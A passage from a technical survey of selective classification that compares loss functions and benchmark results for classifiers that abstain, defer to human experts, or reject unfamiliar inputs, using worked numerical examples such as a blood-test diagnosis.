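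Their other solution is to train in two stages. The first stage trains an ordinary classifier h with cross-entropy. The second keeps h fixed and trains the rejector with

1[h(x) ≠ y] e^{r(x)} + c e^{−r(x)}

Since h is now fixed, its error count doesn't have to be smooth. The best rejector is r(x) = ½ ln(c/q), where q is the probability that h is wrong at x. The classifier then answers when q is below c, which is the optimal rule for h. If h is wrong 10% of the time at some input and c = 0.3, then r = 0.55 and the classifier answers. If h is wrong 40% of the time, r = −0.14 and it abstains. The same method can train the extra output K+1, with r(x) equal to the highest class score minus the score of K+1.

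The second stage needs examples that h was not trained on, as does any rejector fitted to a fixed classifier. Training both functions together might have given a better classifier.

### Guarantees for limited models

Mao and colleagues also bound the excess risk when training stops short of the surrogate's minimum. For the K+1 loss with cross-entropy, and leaving aside the limits of the model,

excess risk ≤ √(2(2 − c) × excess surrogate risk)

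At c = 0.2, a surrogate risk 0.01 above its minimum guarantees only that the true risk is within 0.19 of its minimum. To guarantee that the true risk is within 0.02, the surrogate risk must be within about 0.0001 of its minimum. For the mean absolute error, the bound is K+1 times the excess surrogate risk, which is tighter near the minimum but grows with the number of classes.

Mao and colleagues present these bounds as guarantees for restricted families of functions, such as linear models. The full bounds include a gap, which measures how much worse the best function in the family does than scores chosen separately at every input. The theorem for the K+1 loss also assumes that the family can produce any set of scores at any single input. Under that assumption, the bound is equivalent to one that compares the classifier with the best of all possible functions, so it doesn't guarantee that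 training will find the best classifier in the family.

Minimizing the K+1 cross-entropy loss can make a linear classifier abstain unnecessarily. Suppose healthy patients have test readings of −3 or −1, ill patients have readings of 1 or 3, and 90% of each group have the more extreme reading. A linear classifier can diagnose everyone correctly without abstaining. But with c = 0.2 and three linear scores, the loss is smallest when the scores for healthy, ill and abstain are about −0.72x, 0.72x and 1.82, where x is the reading. The score for "ill" is 2.16 at a reading of 3, so the classifier answers, but only 0.72 at a reading of 1, so it abstains. It abstains on 10% of patients overall and has a risk of 0.02, when zero was possible.

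The reason is that the ideal softmax value of K+1 is the same at every input. To keep it constant, the abstain score would have to stay a fixed distance below the winning class score, which is three times as high at a reading of 3 as at a reading of 1, and no linear score can do that. In 2023, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues proved that the K+1 cross-entropy loss can fail in this way even when the family contains a perfect solution. Two-stage training avoids the failure here because the first stage separates the two classes and leaves no errors for the second, so the classifier always answers.

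Mao and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table combines results from their two papers and shows the abstention-cost risk in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (c = 0.05) | CIFAR-100 (c = 0.15) | SVHN (c = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K+1 output, cross-entropy | 4.48 | 10.40 | 1.61 |
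| K+1 output, generalised cross-entropy | 3.62 | 14.99 | 2.16 |
| Separate rejector, trained jointly with mean absolute error | 3.64 | 14.99 | 2.22 |
| K+1 output, two stages | 3.22 | 9.54 | 0.93 |
| Separate rejector, two stages | 3.31 | 9.23 | 0.94 |

Abstaining on every image would give a risk of 5%, 15% and 3%. The two results of 14.99% on CIFAR-100 therefore almost certainly come from networks that abstained on nearly every image. Mao and colleagues attribute the failure of the generalised cross-entropy to its bound, which is about twice as loose with 100 classes as with 10.

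A more direct explanation comes from the course of training. At c = 0.15, the label K+1 has 46% of the total weight and each of the 100 classes has about 0.5%, so a network can reduce its loss quickly by abstaining everywhere. Once the output for the true class has fallen to 0.001, the gradient that would raise it again is less than 1% as large under the generalised cross-entropy as under cross-entropy, and it is even smaller under the mean absolute error.

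Two-stage training has the lowest risk on all three datasets, and it makes little difference whether the second stage trains an extra output or a separate rejector. Mao and colleagues attribute its advantage to finding a perfect solution if the family contains one. That may be part of the reason, but deep networks can shape the abstain score in ways that linear models can't. The tables leave out the simplest competitor, a threshold on the softmax values of the first-stage network. Mao and colleagues omitted it because Cao and colleagues had found that it did worse than the trained losses, but that comparison did not include the losses that did best here.

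### When an expert takes over

In many applications, someone else decides when the classifier doesn't. Mozannar and Sontag designed their loss for learning to defer, in which the output K+1 passes the input to an expert, such as a radiologist. The loss for deferring is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right. The expert's probability of error at that input therefore replaces the fixed loss c, and the optimal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

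The training data need the expert's label for each example as well as the true one. The loss is

−ln s_y − 1[expert is right] × ln s_{K+1}

An example gets the second label K+1 only if the expert labelled it correctly. If the expert is right with probability a at input x, the best outputs are p(y|x)/(1 + a) for each class y and a/(1 + a) for K+1. Setting a = 1 − c gives the earlier formulas.

With posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.333, 0.167, 0.056 and 0.444, so the classifier defers. If the expert is right only half the time, the last output falls to 0.333 and the class 1 output rises to 0.400, so the classifier predicts class 1. Unlike in ordinary abstention, the ideal extra output varies with the input, because the expert is better at some cases than at others. An expert may also know things that the input doesn't contain, such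 as a patient's history, and can then be more accurate than the Bayes classifier.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) penalizes deferring for the expert's errors and adds a fixed fee per query for the expert's time. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the fee is 0.3, the expected penalty for deferring is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the classifier should answer whenever its best guess has a posterior above 0.5. The paper's losses are consistent over all functions, and minimizing them also finds a perfect solution when a limited family contains one.

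Mao's thesis, dated January 2025 and posted online that December, treats ordinary abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost. It brings the K+1 output, the separate rejector and two-stage training into this framework, and extends it to several experts and to predicting numbers instead of classes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites research on deferral for time series, for experts who change over time, and for inputs altered by an attacker.

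Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human expert. Each of the 10,000 test images had labels from about fifty people, and they drew one at random as the expert's answer. This expert was right 95.2% of the time. Half of the images were available for learning about the expert. The competing method trained one model to classify images and another to predict whether the expert would be right, and deferred when it estimated that the expert was more likely to be right than the classifier.

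| Method | Accuracy of classifier and expert together | Share the classifier answers | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| K+1 loss | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Two separate confidence estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The system trained with the K+1 loss was about one percentage point more accurate than the expert alone, and it asked the expert about 48% of images. The system with separate estimates was no more accurate than the expert, but it asked about only 21%. If each query had a fee of more than about 4% of the loss from an error, the system with separate estimates would have the lower total loss. Neither method accounted for a fee in training, so the comparison could change if both did.

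The extra output helps most when data are scarce, because it needs only one network. In another CIFAR-10 test, the expert recognised five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, training with the K+1 loss gave an accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the separate estimates.

Deferral can also let a simple classifier concentrate on cases that the expert gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag put an adjustable weight on the term −ln s_y for examples that the expert gets right. They simulated data with two groups of inputs and an expert that was good at one of them. A linear model trained with this weight set to zero was 6.4 points more accurate than separate estimates, but with the full weight it was no more accurate.

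With a zero weight, the loss is no longer consistent. Suppose one class has a posterior of 0.9 and the expert is right 60% of the time whatever the true class. That class then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, against 0.6 for K+1, so the network defers to the expert even though its own best guess is much more reliable.

Deferral can affect fairness as well as accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag also trained classifiers to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The difference in false-positive rates was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system deferred according to separate confidence estimates, the difference rose to 0.45. The K+1 loss did not reduce the difference significantly.

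## Do deep networks gain from a trained abstention output?

A neural network can abstain without special training by rejecting any input whose largest softmax value falls below a threshold. Changing the coverage requires only a new threshold. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), traces this method to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) and to Geifman and El-Yaniv, who called it softmax response.

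A network may be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, since ordinary training doesn't prepare it to abstain. In 2019 and 2020, researchers proposed four ways to build abstention into training. The Deep Abstaining Classifier, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training add a K+1 output, while SelectiveNet adds a separate selection head. None of them uses the K+1 loss of Mozannar and Sontag, which is consistent with Chow's rule.

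### The Deep Abstaining Classifier

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, let a network abstain on training examples at a price. Let a be the softmax value of K+1 and s_y that of the true class. The loss is

(1 − a) × (−ln(s_y/(1 − a))) + w ln(1/(1 − a))

The first term is the cross-entropy among the K classes, and it shrinks as the network abstains more. The second term penalizes abstaining, with weight w. If w = 0, the network can reduce its loss to zero by abstaining on every input. If w is very large, a is close to 0 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

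Between these extremes, the best a depends on H, the entropy of the posteriors, which is the lowest expected cross-entropy at that input. Minimising (1 − a)H − w ln(1 − a) gives a = 1 − w/H if H > w and a = 0 otherwise. With w = 0.5, the best a is 0.28 for two equally likely classes and 0.78 for ten.

Thulasidasan and colleagues change w during training. For the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the network can't abstain. After that, w starts so low that the network abstains on all but the easiest examples, then rises steadily so that the network answers more examples.

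The abstention output was meant to find bad training labels. In one experiment, 10% of the 5,000 training photographs were smudged and given random labels. An ordinary network's test accuracy fell from over 82% to under 75%. The abstaining network came to abstain on about 10% of the training photographs, and on test data it picked out the smudged ones almost perfectly. In a harder version, every training photograph of a monkey was given a random label, and the network abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set.

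On the smudged data, however, the abstaining network had nearly the same error at each coverage as an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. The improvement came from deleting the training photographs that the abstaining network rejected and training a new network, without an abstention output, on the rest. Timing also mattered, because the abstaining network began to memorise the random labels late in training.

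### Betting on the answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. A gambler with a stake of 1 bets a share b_y on each class y and keeps a share b₀ in reserve. If y wins, every unit bet on it pays o and the other bets are lost, so the gambler ends up with o b_y + b₀. Over many races these returns multiply, so the gambler whose wealth grows fastest in the long run is the one who maximises the expected logarithm:

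Σ p(y|x) ln(o b_y + b₀), summed over the K classes y

The network's class outputs are the bets, and its K+1 output is the reserve. The loss is −ln(o s_y + s_{K+1}), where y is the true class.

To see when the gambler should bet at all, start with the whole stake in reserve and move a tiny amount ε to class y. The gambler then has 1 + (o − 1)ε if y wins and 1 − ε if it loses. The expected logarithm changes by about

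p(y|x)(o − 1)ε − (1 − p(y|x))ε = (o p(y|x) − 1)ε

This is positive only if p(y|x) is above 1/o. Because the logarithm is concave, if no tiny bet helps, no larger bet or combination of bets helps either. The ideal gambler therefore reserves the whole stake exactly when no posterior exceeds 1/o. This matches Chow's rule with an abstention cost of c = 1 − 1/o, so a payoff of 1.25 corresponds to c = 0.2. If o is below 1, the gambler never bets. If o is above K, the gambler never keeps a reserve, because spreading the stake evenly over all K classes guarantees a profit.

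In practice, Liu and colleagues abstain when the reserve is above a threshold, which they adjust to get the coverage they want. The size of the reserve is a less reliable guide than whether the gambler bets at all. At a payoff of 2.2, the ideal reserve for an input with two equally likely classes is zero, because betting half the stake on each returns 1.1 whichever wins. The network's answer would still be wrong half the time. For an image with a posterior of 0.9 for one class and the rest spread thinly over nine others, the ideal reserve is 0.18. A threshold on the reserve would therefore accept the input with two equally likely classes before the image with a posterior of 0.9.

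Low payoffs also made training unstable. On CIFAR-10, networks trained from the start with o below 6.3 ended up abstaining on every image, so Liu and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs. They noted that the best reserve can be computed directly from the posteriors, without training a network to produce it. In their view, the core of the method was that the loss led the network to a better internal representation of the images.

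### Self-Adaptive Training

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, use the network's own predictions to decide which training examples deserve doubt. The loss is

−t ln s_y − (1 − t) ln s_{K+1}

Here t is a running average of s_y, the softmax value that the network gives the example's label. It stays at 1 for a set number of epochs, and then, by default, each epoch replaces t with 0.9t + 0.1s_y. If a photograph has the label "cat" but the network keeps giving "cat" a value near 0.3, t falls towards 0.3 and most of the weight moves to K+1. If the network soon gives the label a value near 1, t stays near 1 and the photograph trains the network almost as usual. Mozannar and Sontag's loss, by contrast, gives K+1 the same weight for every example when the cost of abstaining is fixed.

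If the running averages equalled the true posteriors, the ideal K+1 output would be 1 minus the sum of the squared posteriors. We can then compare the ideal outputs of all three K+1 methods on the two inputs that a separate rejector trained with cross-entropy ranked in the wrong order. Input A has posteriors of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and input B has 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175.

| Score for abstaining | Input A | Input B |
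|---|---|---|
| 1 − largest posterior | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Deep Abstaining Classifier, w = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Deep Gamblers, o = 2.2 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 0.50 | 0.52 |

A classifier that can answer only one of the two should answer B, where its best guess is right more often, but all three trained outputs would lead it to answer A. This problem does not occur with two classes. Real networks only approximate these ideal values, but with more than two classes there is no theoretical reason to expect the K+1 outputs to select better than an accurate softmax value.

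### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) gave the network a selection head that outputs a number g(x) between 0 and 1 for each input. The loss for the prediction head is the average cross-entropy weighted by g(x), plus a penalty if the average of g(x) falls below a target coverage. Suppose four images have cross-entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0. Answering all four gives an average of 0.9. Setting g to 0 for the last image and 1 for the others lowers the average to 0.2 at 75% coverage, with no penalty if the target is 70%.

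The network might then ignore hard images and overfit the easy ones. An auxiliary head prevents this by training on every image with ordinary cross-entropy. It shares the network's main layers and is not used after training. SelectiveNet is less convenient than a softmax threshold because each target coverage requires training a new network.

### Early results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues compared their method with published results for the others on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of errors among the answers.

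| Coverage | Self-Adaptive Training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05 | 6.12 | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| 95% | 3.37 | 3.49 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| 90% | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

At 95% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training makes about a quarter fewer errors than the softmax threshold, but it also makes fewer at 100% coverage, when neither network abstains. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each method rejects 500 of them at 95% coverage. Rejection reduces the softmax threshold's errors from 679 to about 432, so 247 of its 500 rejections were errors. It reduces Self-Adaptive Training's errors from 605 to 320, so 285 of its rejections were errors. Self-Adaptive Training therefore makes 112 fewer errors at 95% coverage, but it already made 74 fewer before either network abstained,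 and only the remaining 38 are due to better selection of which images to reject.

By the same arithmetic, Deep Gamblers caught 280 errors. The calculation doesn't work for SelectiveNet, because the 6.79% came from a different network than the one tested at 95% coverage. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the unequal starting points were a small problem for their comparison. Their error bars also came from networks trained with neighbouring payoffs rather than repeated runs with the same payoff. At 70% coverage, only about eight errors in 7,000 answers separate the four methods.

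### Swapping the selector

In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested where the advantage comes from by training networks with the special losses, then ignoring the trained selection output and putting a threshold on the largest softmax value instead. The error went down, whereas it should have gone up if the trained output were the source of the gains. They concluded that the special losses had helped by producing a classifier that generalises better. They also proposed adding the average entropy of the softmax outputs to the loss, which pushes the network towards more decisive predictions.

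Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, using CIFAR-100, 100 ImageNet classes, and Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs. The table gives the percentage of answered inputs that were misclassified. "Own" means that the method's trained output chose which inputs to answer. SYNC is their method.

| Dataset and coverage | SelectiveNet, own | softmax | Deep Gamblers, own | softmax | SYNC, own | softmax |
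|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 12.1 | 8.9 | 16.1 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 10.4 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet-100, 70% | 8.3 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet-100, 50% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 18.9 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Stanford Cars, 70% | 23.7 | 23.1 | 26.2 | 23.0 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Stanford Cars, 50% | 15.5 | 15.4 | 21.8 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 15.2 |

For Deep Gamblers, the swap helps on all three datasets. On ImageNet-100, its own output barely lowers the error, from 20.8% when the network answers everything to 18.9% when it answers half. For SelectiveNet, the swap more than halves the error on CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage but makes little difference on Stanford Cars. Mishra and colleagues blame SelectiveNet's loss, which relies on the network making errors on its training images. A network that classifies nearly all of them correctly gives the selection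 head few mistakes to learn from.

These results support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the trained output is often a worse selector than the softmax value. Their other conclusion, that the special losses produce a better classifier, is harder to judge from this experiment because Mishra and colleagues report results for an ordinary network only at full coverage. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network's error is 22.3%. Deep Gamblers has an error of 21.7% in one of their tables and 22.4% in another, so its advantage may be no larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-100, the errors are 21.8% for the ordinary network, 21.1% for SelectiveNet and 20.8% for Deep Gamblers.

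SYNC adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss that penalises the squared difference between g(x) and the largest softmax value raised to a power γ. This term gives the selection head a training signal even when the network makes no errors in training. On ImageNet-100, SYNC's selection head has a lower error than a softmax threshold on the same network from 90% coverage down to 20%. This contradicts the view that a trained selector adds nothing.

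The evidence from CIFAR-100 is weaker. The softmax threshold does better there at every coverage from 90% to 20%. The table for that dataset uses γ = 0.5 for SYNC's own head and 2.5 for the softmax threshold, values that Mishra and colleagues recommend after comparing errors on the same dataset. SYNC isn't best at every coverage on ImageNet-100 either, where a SelectiveNet with softmax selection has the lowest error at 20% and 10%.

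### A test on 44 datasets

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, such as financial and medical records. All methods used the same network architecture within each dataset, and the coverage targets ranged from 70% to 99%. Because some datasets are harder than others, Pugnana and colleagues divided each error rate by that of always predicting the most common class. The table shows the averages.

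| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, softmax selection | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Single network, softmax threshold | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Regression on the classifier's loss | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The plain softmax threshold had the second-lowest average error, behind an ensemble of networks trained from different starting points. The ensemble abstains when the average of the networks' largest softmax values is low. Its advantage is negligible with two classes. With more classes it reduces the error by about 8%, but it requires training ten networks instead of one. Deep Gamblers had the highest average error with two classes, 0.564 at 70% coverage.

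Franc and colleagues proposed the regression in the last row to predict a classifier's loss from the input. With more than two classes, it failed to choose what to reject, since the error was the same at 70% coverage as at 99%. The classifier is also worse to begin with, because the method trains it on only half the training data and reserves the other half for the regression.

Most differences between methods were not statistically significant. At each coverage, between 8 and 14 of the 18 methods formed a top group that the test couldn't separate. A test of 18 methods on a few dozen datasets will miss small differences, so the methods in this group may not be equally good. Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet were each significantly worse than the leaders at least once. SelectiveNet with softmax selection was never significantly worse, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding, but the version that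 also used the entropy term was. Self-Adaptive Training was never significantly worse than the leaders, whichever selector it used, so the benchmark gives little reason to replace its K+1 output or to prefer it to a plain network.

Pugnana and colleagues also tried Geifman and El-Yaniv's search for a threshold that keeps the error below a cap. They set the cap at one tenth of the error from always predicting the most common class. The ensemble's error averaged about a third of the cap, but the regression's averaged about three times the cap, even though the search was supposed to fail only once in a thousand times.

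### The gap to a perfect selector

A perfect selector would reject all of a classifier's errors before any of its correct answers. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network makes 679 errors, so at 95% coverage a perfect selector would leave 179 of them, an error rate of 1.9%. The softmax threshold has an error rate of 4.55%, which is 2.7 percentage points higher. For Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, the gap is about 2.3 points, so neither is close to a perfect selector. Most of their advantage over the baseline at this coverage comes from the classifier's lower error.

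*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) attributes this gap to five sources: unavoidable noise in the labels, a classifier too simple for the task, a confidence score that ranks inputs badly, small samples, and imperfect training or a change in the population. Recalibration does little to improve the ranking, because stretching or compressing the confidence scale leaves the inputs in the same order. However, temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one constant before the softmax, can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes.

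They tested this on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-Adaptive Training narrowed it slightly, and an ensemble of five networks narrowed it most. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that methods such as Self-Adaptive Training change the accuracy and the ranking together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In this dispute, "a better classifier" can therefore mean one that makes fewer wrong predictions or one whose softmax values better indicate which predictions are wrong. Feng and colleagues' swap rules out the trained output as the source of a gain, but it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement.

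Their bound on the gap is less convincing than the experiments. Suppose class 1 has a posterior of 0.3 at every input and a poor classifier always predicts it. At 30% coverage, a perfect selector would have 100% accuracy and this classifier has 30%, so the gap is 0.7. The terms of the bound add up to only 0.3 because the term for a poor classifier is zero here. The bound would hold if that term measured how many more errors the classifier makes than the Bayes classifier.

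Ensembles have the broadest support, since they did best both on the 44 datasets and on CIFAR-100. Self-Adaptive Training does less well as the tests get broader, with a clear lead on CIFAR-10, a slight gain on CIFAR-100 and no significant advantage across the benchmark. The reasons to distrust the trained outputs of SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers come from the benchmark and from Mishra and colleagues' three image datasets, and SYNC's result on ImageNet-100 is the main exception. No dataset in the benchmark has more than about 300,000 examples, and none contains text or audio. All these comparisons fix the coverage, so they test only how well a score ranks inputs. A fixed threshold of 1 − c also requires accurate probabilities, and temperature scaling may help a great deal there.

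### Which inputs do the networks reject?

Two methods with the same error and coverage can reject very different inputs. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples, Pugnana and colleagues measured that class's share of the answered inputs. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods cut this share by more than half. SelectiveNet reduced it to 37.5% of its original level. With that reduction, if 20% of patients were ill, 7.5% of those who received an answer would be ill, as would nearly half of those passed to a doctor. Chow's rule would also reject a rare class more often if it had lower posteriors, as rare classes often do, so the imbalance is not necessarily a mistake. Only two methods kept the balance between the classes, and both choose their rejections to protect the ranking of the rare class against the common one.

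Pugnana and colleagues also gave the networks images made of random pixels, which a good selector should always reject. An ensemble that abstained when the entropy of its outputs was high did best. With thresholds set for 99% and 70% coverage on ordinary images, it answered 46% and 15% of the random ones. The ensemble with softmax selection answered 70% and 22% at those coverages. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods answered nearly every random image at every coverage.

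## What changes when K+1 means "none of the known classes"?

When K+1 is the correct label for inputs from outside the known classes, the α-risk used by Fang and colleagues replaces the abstention-cost risk. It weights a classifier's risk on outside inputs by α and its risk on known-class inputs by 1 − α. The density of known-class inputs is f_in(x), and the density of outside inputs is f_out(x). The share of outside inputs among all inputs the classifier receives, π, is usually unknown and may change over time.

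With α = π, the α-risk is the overall risk, which can be low even when a classifier fails on rare inputs. If 1% of patients have a third disease, misdiagnosing all of them adds at most one percentage point to the overall error rate. Fang and colleagues therefore look for learning algorithms whose α-risk approaches the minimum for every α from 0 to 1, which requires good performance on both groups.

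A hospital that knows π can use it to choose α. If misdiagnosing a patient with the third disease is w times as bad as any other error, the right weight satisfies α/(1 − α) = wπ/(1 − π). With π = 1% and w = 10, α is about 0.09.

### The optimal rule

Under the 0/1 loss, predicting class y at an input x is wrong for every outside input and for every known-class input of a different class. It adds

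(1 − α) f_in(x) (1 − p(y|x)) + α f_out(x)

to the α-risk. The label K+1 is wrong only for known-class inputs, so it adds (1 − α) f_in(x). The best output is therefore K+1 when

α f_out(x) > (1 − α) f_in(x) max p(y|x)

and the most probable class otherwise.

In the blood test, suppose readings from patients with the third disease are spread evenly between 0 and 200, so f_out = 0.005, and let α = 0.1. At a reading of 90, f_in is about 0.00022 and the posterior of illness is 0.999999. The left side of the rule is 0.0005 and the right side is 0.0002, so the classifier should output K+1. At a reading of 45, the posterior is only 0.5, but the right side is 0.0058, so the classifier should name one of the two known classes. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 instead diagnoses the patient at 90 and abstains at 45.

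Doubt between the known classes has a limited effect on the α-risk rule, because the largest posterior is always between 1/K and 1. With two classes, this doubt can at most halve the right side of the rule. The ratio f_out(x)/f_in(x) varies far more, from about 0.25 at a reading of 60 to 23 at 90 and roughly 10¹⁷ at 150.

The rule also depends on where the outside inputs fall. If the third disease instead produces readings in a bell curve around 45 with a standard deviation of 5, the left side at 45 rises to 0.0080. The classifier should then output K+1 for the patient at 45 and diagnose the patient at 90 as ill. Data from healthy and ill patients are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which rule is right.

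### Confidence and familiarity

A softmax over K classes assigns no probability to the input belonging to none of them. Suppose the true probabilities of healthy, ill and the third disease are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for one patient, and 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90 for another. A network trained without examples of the third disease would ideally output 0.5 and 0.5 for the first patient, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the second. A threshold on the largest output therefore rejects the first patient before the second, even though the second is far more likely to have the third disease. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that in some problems every such threshold disagrees with the optimal rule.

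In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of mistake in trained networks. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the networks are unsure which label to give even though the photographs are familiar. Scores based on uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.6 at telling these photographs from those of outside classes. The AUROC is the probability that the score rates a random known input as more familiar than a random outside one, so guessing gives 0.5. The networks were also as confident on photographs of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, as on ImageNet itself. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of outside images on average.

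Measuring distance in the network's internal features has a similar weakness. Training a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks doesn't require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues tested such a network on dogs, a distance score detected them with an AUROC of 0.537.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking inputs by the density f_in(x) is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates known inputs from uniform noise. Estimating the density therefore suits the blood test with evenly spread outside readings, but it is a poor choice for photographs, because a picture of an unfamiliar animal looks nothing like random pixels.

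### Penalizing both kinds of failure

Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues combine the two grounds for abstaining in one objective. In terms of c and α, it is

combined risk = (1 − α) [P_in(answers and is wrong) + c × P_in(abstains)] + α × P_out(answers)

Here P_in and P_out are probabilities among known-class and outside inputs, and the part in square brackets is the abstention-cost risk on known-class inputs. Answering an outside input has a loss of 1, and rejecting one has no loss. Comparing the losses at a single input gives the optimal rule, which is to output K+1 when

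1 − max p(y|x) + (α/(1 − α)) g(x) > c, where g(x) = f_out(x)/f_in(x)

With α = 0 this is Chow's rule, and with c = 1 it is the α-risk rule. For values in between, the rule adds doubt and unfamiliarity together. The table shows the blood test with evenly spread outside readings, α = 0.1 and c = 0.2, so α/(1 − α) = 1/9.

| Reading | 1 − largest posterior | g(x)/9 | Sum | Chow's rule | α-risk rule | Combined rule |
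|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.500 | 0.043 | 0.543 | K+1 | answer | K+1 |
| 50 | 0.182 | 0.038 | 0.220 | answer | answer | K+1 |
| 60 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.039 | answer | answer | answer |
| 80 | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.206 | answer | answer | K+1 |
| 90 | 0.000 | 2.507 | 2.507 | answer | K+1 | K+1 |

At 50, Chow's rule and the α-risk rule both give a diagnosis, but the combined rule does not. The doubtful diagnosis is barely acceptable by itself, but the small chance of a third disease pushes the total above 0.2.

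A limit can replace c here too, but the effect of Narasimhan and colleagues' cap on rejections depends on π. If half of all inputs come from outside and the cap is 20%, even a perfect classifier has to answer three-fifths of the outside inputs. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) instead requires the classifier to answer at least a share φ of known-class inputs. It minimises (1 − α) times the selective risk on those inputs plus α times the share of outside inputs answered. The optimal rule uses the score 1 − max p(y|x) + (αφ/(1 − α)) g(x), with a threshold set so that the classifier answers the required share of known-class inputs, and neither this rule nor the objective contains π.

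The optimal rule adds its two terms, whereas SIRC, an earlier method by Xia and Bouganis, multiplies a measure of doubt by a factor that grows with unfamiliarity. At a reading of 90, the doubt is about one in a million, so the product stays small unless the other factor is very large. SIRC did well in the experiments in *SCOD*, but it is not optimal even when both of its scores are exact.

On simulated data, Franc and colleagues required classifiers to answer at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of outside ones. A classifier that used only g(x) got 15.7% of its answers to known inputs wrong. Adding the conditional risk with a suitable weight reduced this to 13.3%. A classifier that used only the conditional risk could not meet both limits.

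### Training with stand-in outliers

The ratio g(x) depends on outside inputs, which are usually missing from the training data. Many methods therefore use stand-in outliers, such as photographs unrelated to the task. The simplest gives them the label K+1, often known as a background class, and trains all K+1 outputs with ordinary cross-entropy. If a share α of the training examples are outliers, the ideal outputs are

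s_y = q(x) p(y|x) for each class, and s_{K+1} = 1 − q(x)

Here q(x) is the probability that the input comes from the known classes rather than from the outliers. Choosing the label with the largest output then gives the α-risk rule, except that the outliers stand in for the real outside inputs. In the blood test with evenly spread outliers, a result of 90 gives outputs of 0.29 for ill and 0.71 for K+1. A result of 45 gives 0.48 for each known class and 0.04 for K+1.

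This K+1 output varies with the input, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's loss with a fixed abstention cost ideally produces a constant one. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed a loss that combines the two. It gives each known example its own label with weight 1 and the label K+1 with weight 1 − c, and it gives each outlier the label K+1. If the outliers' total weight is α/(1 − α) times that of the known examples, predicting the label with the largest output gives the combined rule.

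Outlier exposure, introduced by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich in 2018, keeps the K outputs and trains the network to give each class a probability of 1/K on the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the ideal outputs are

s_y = q(x) p(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/K

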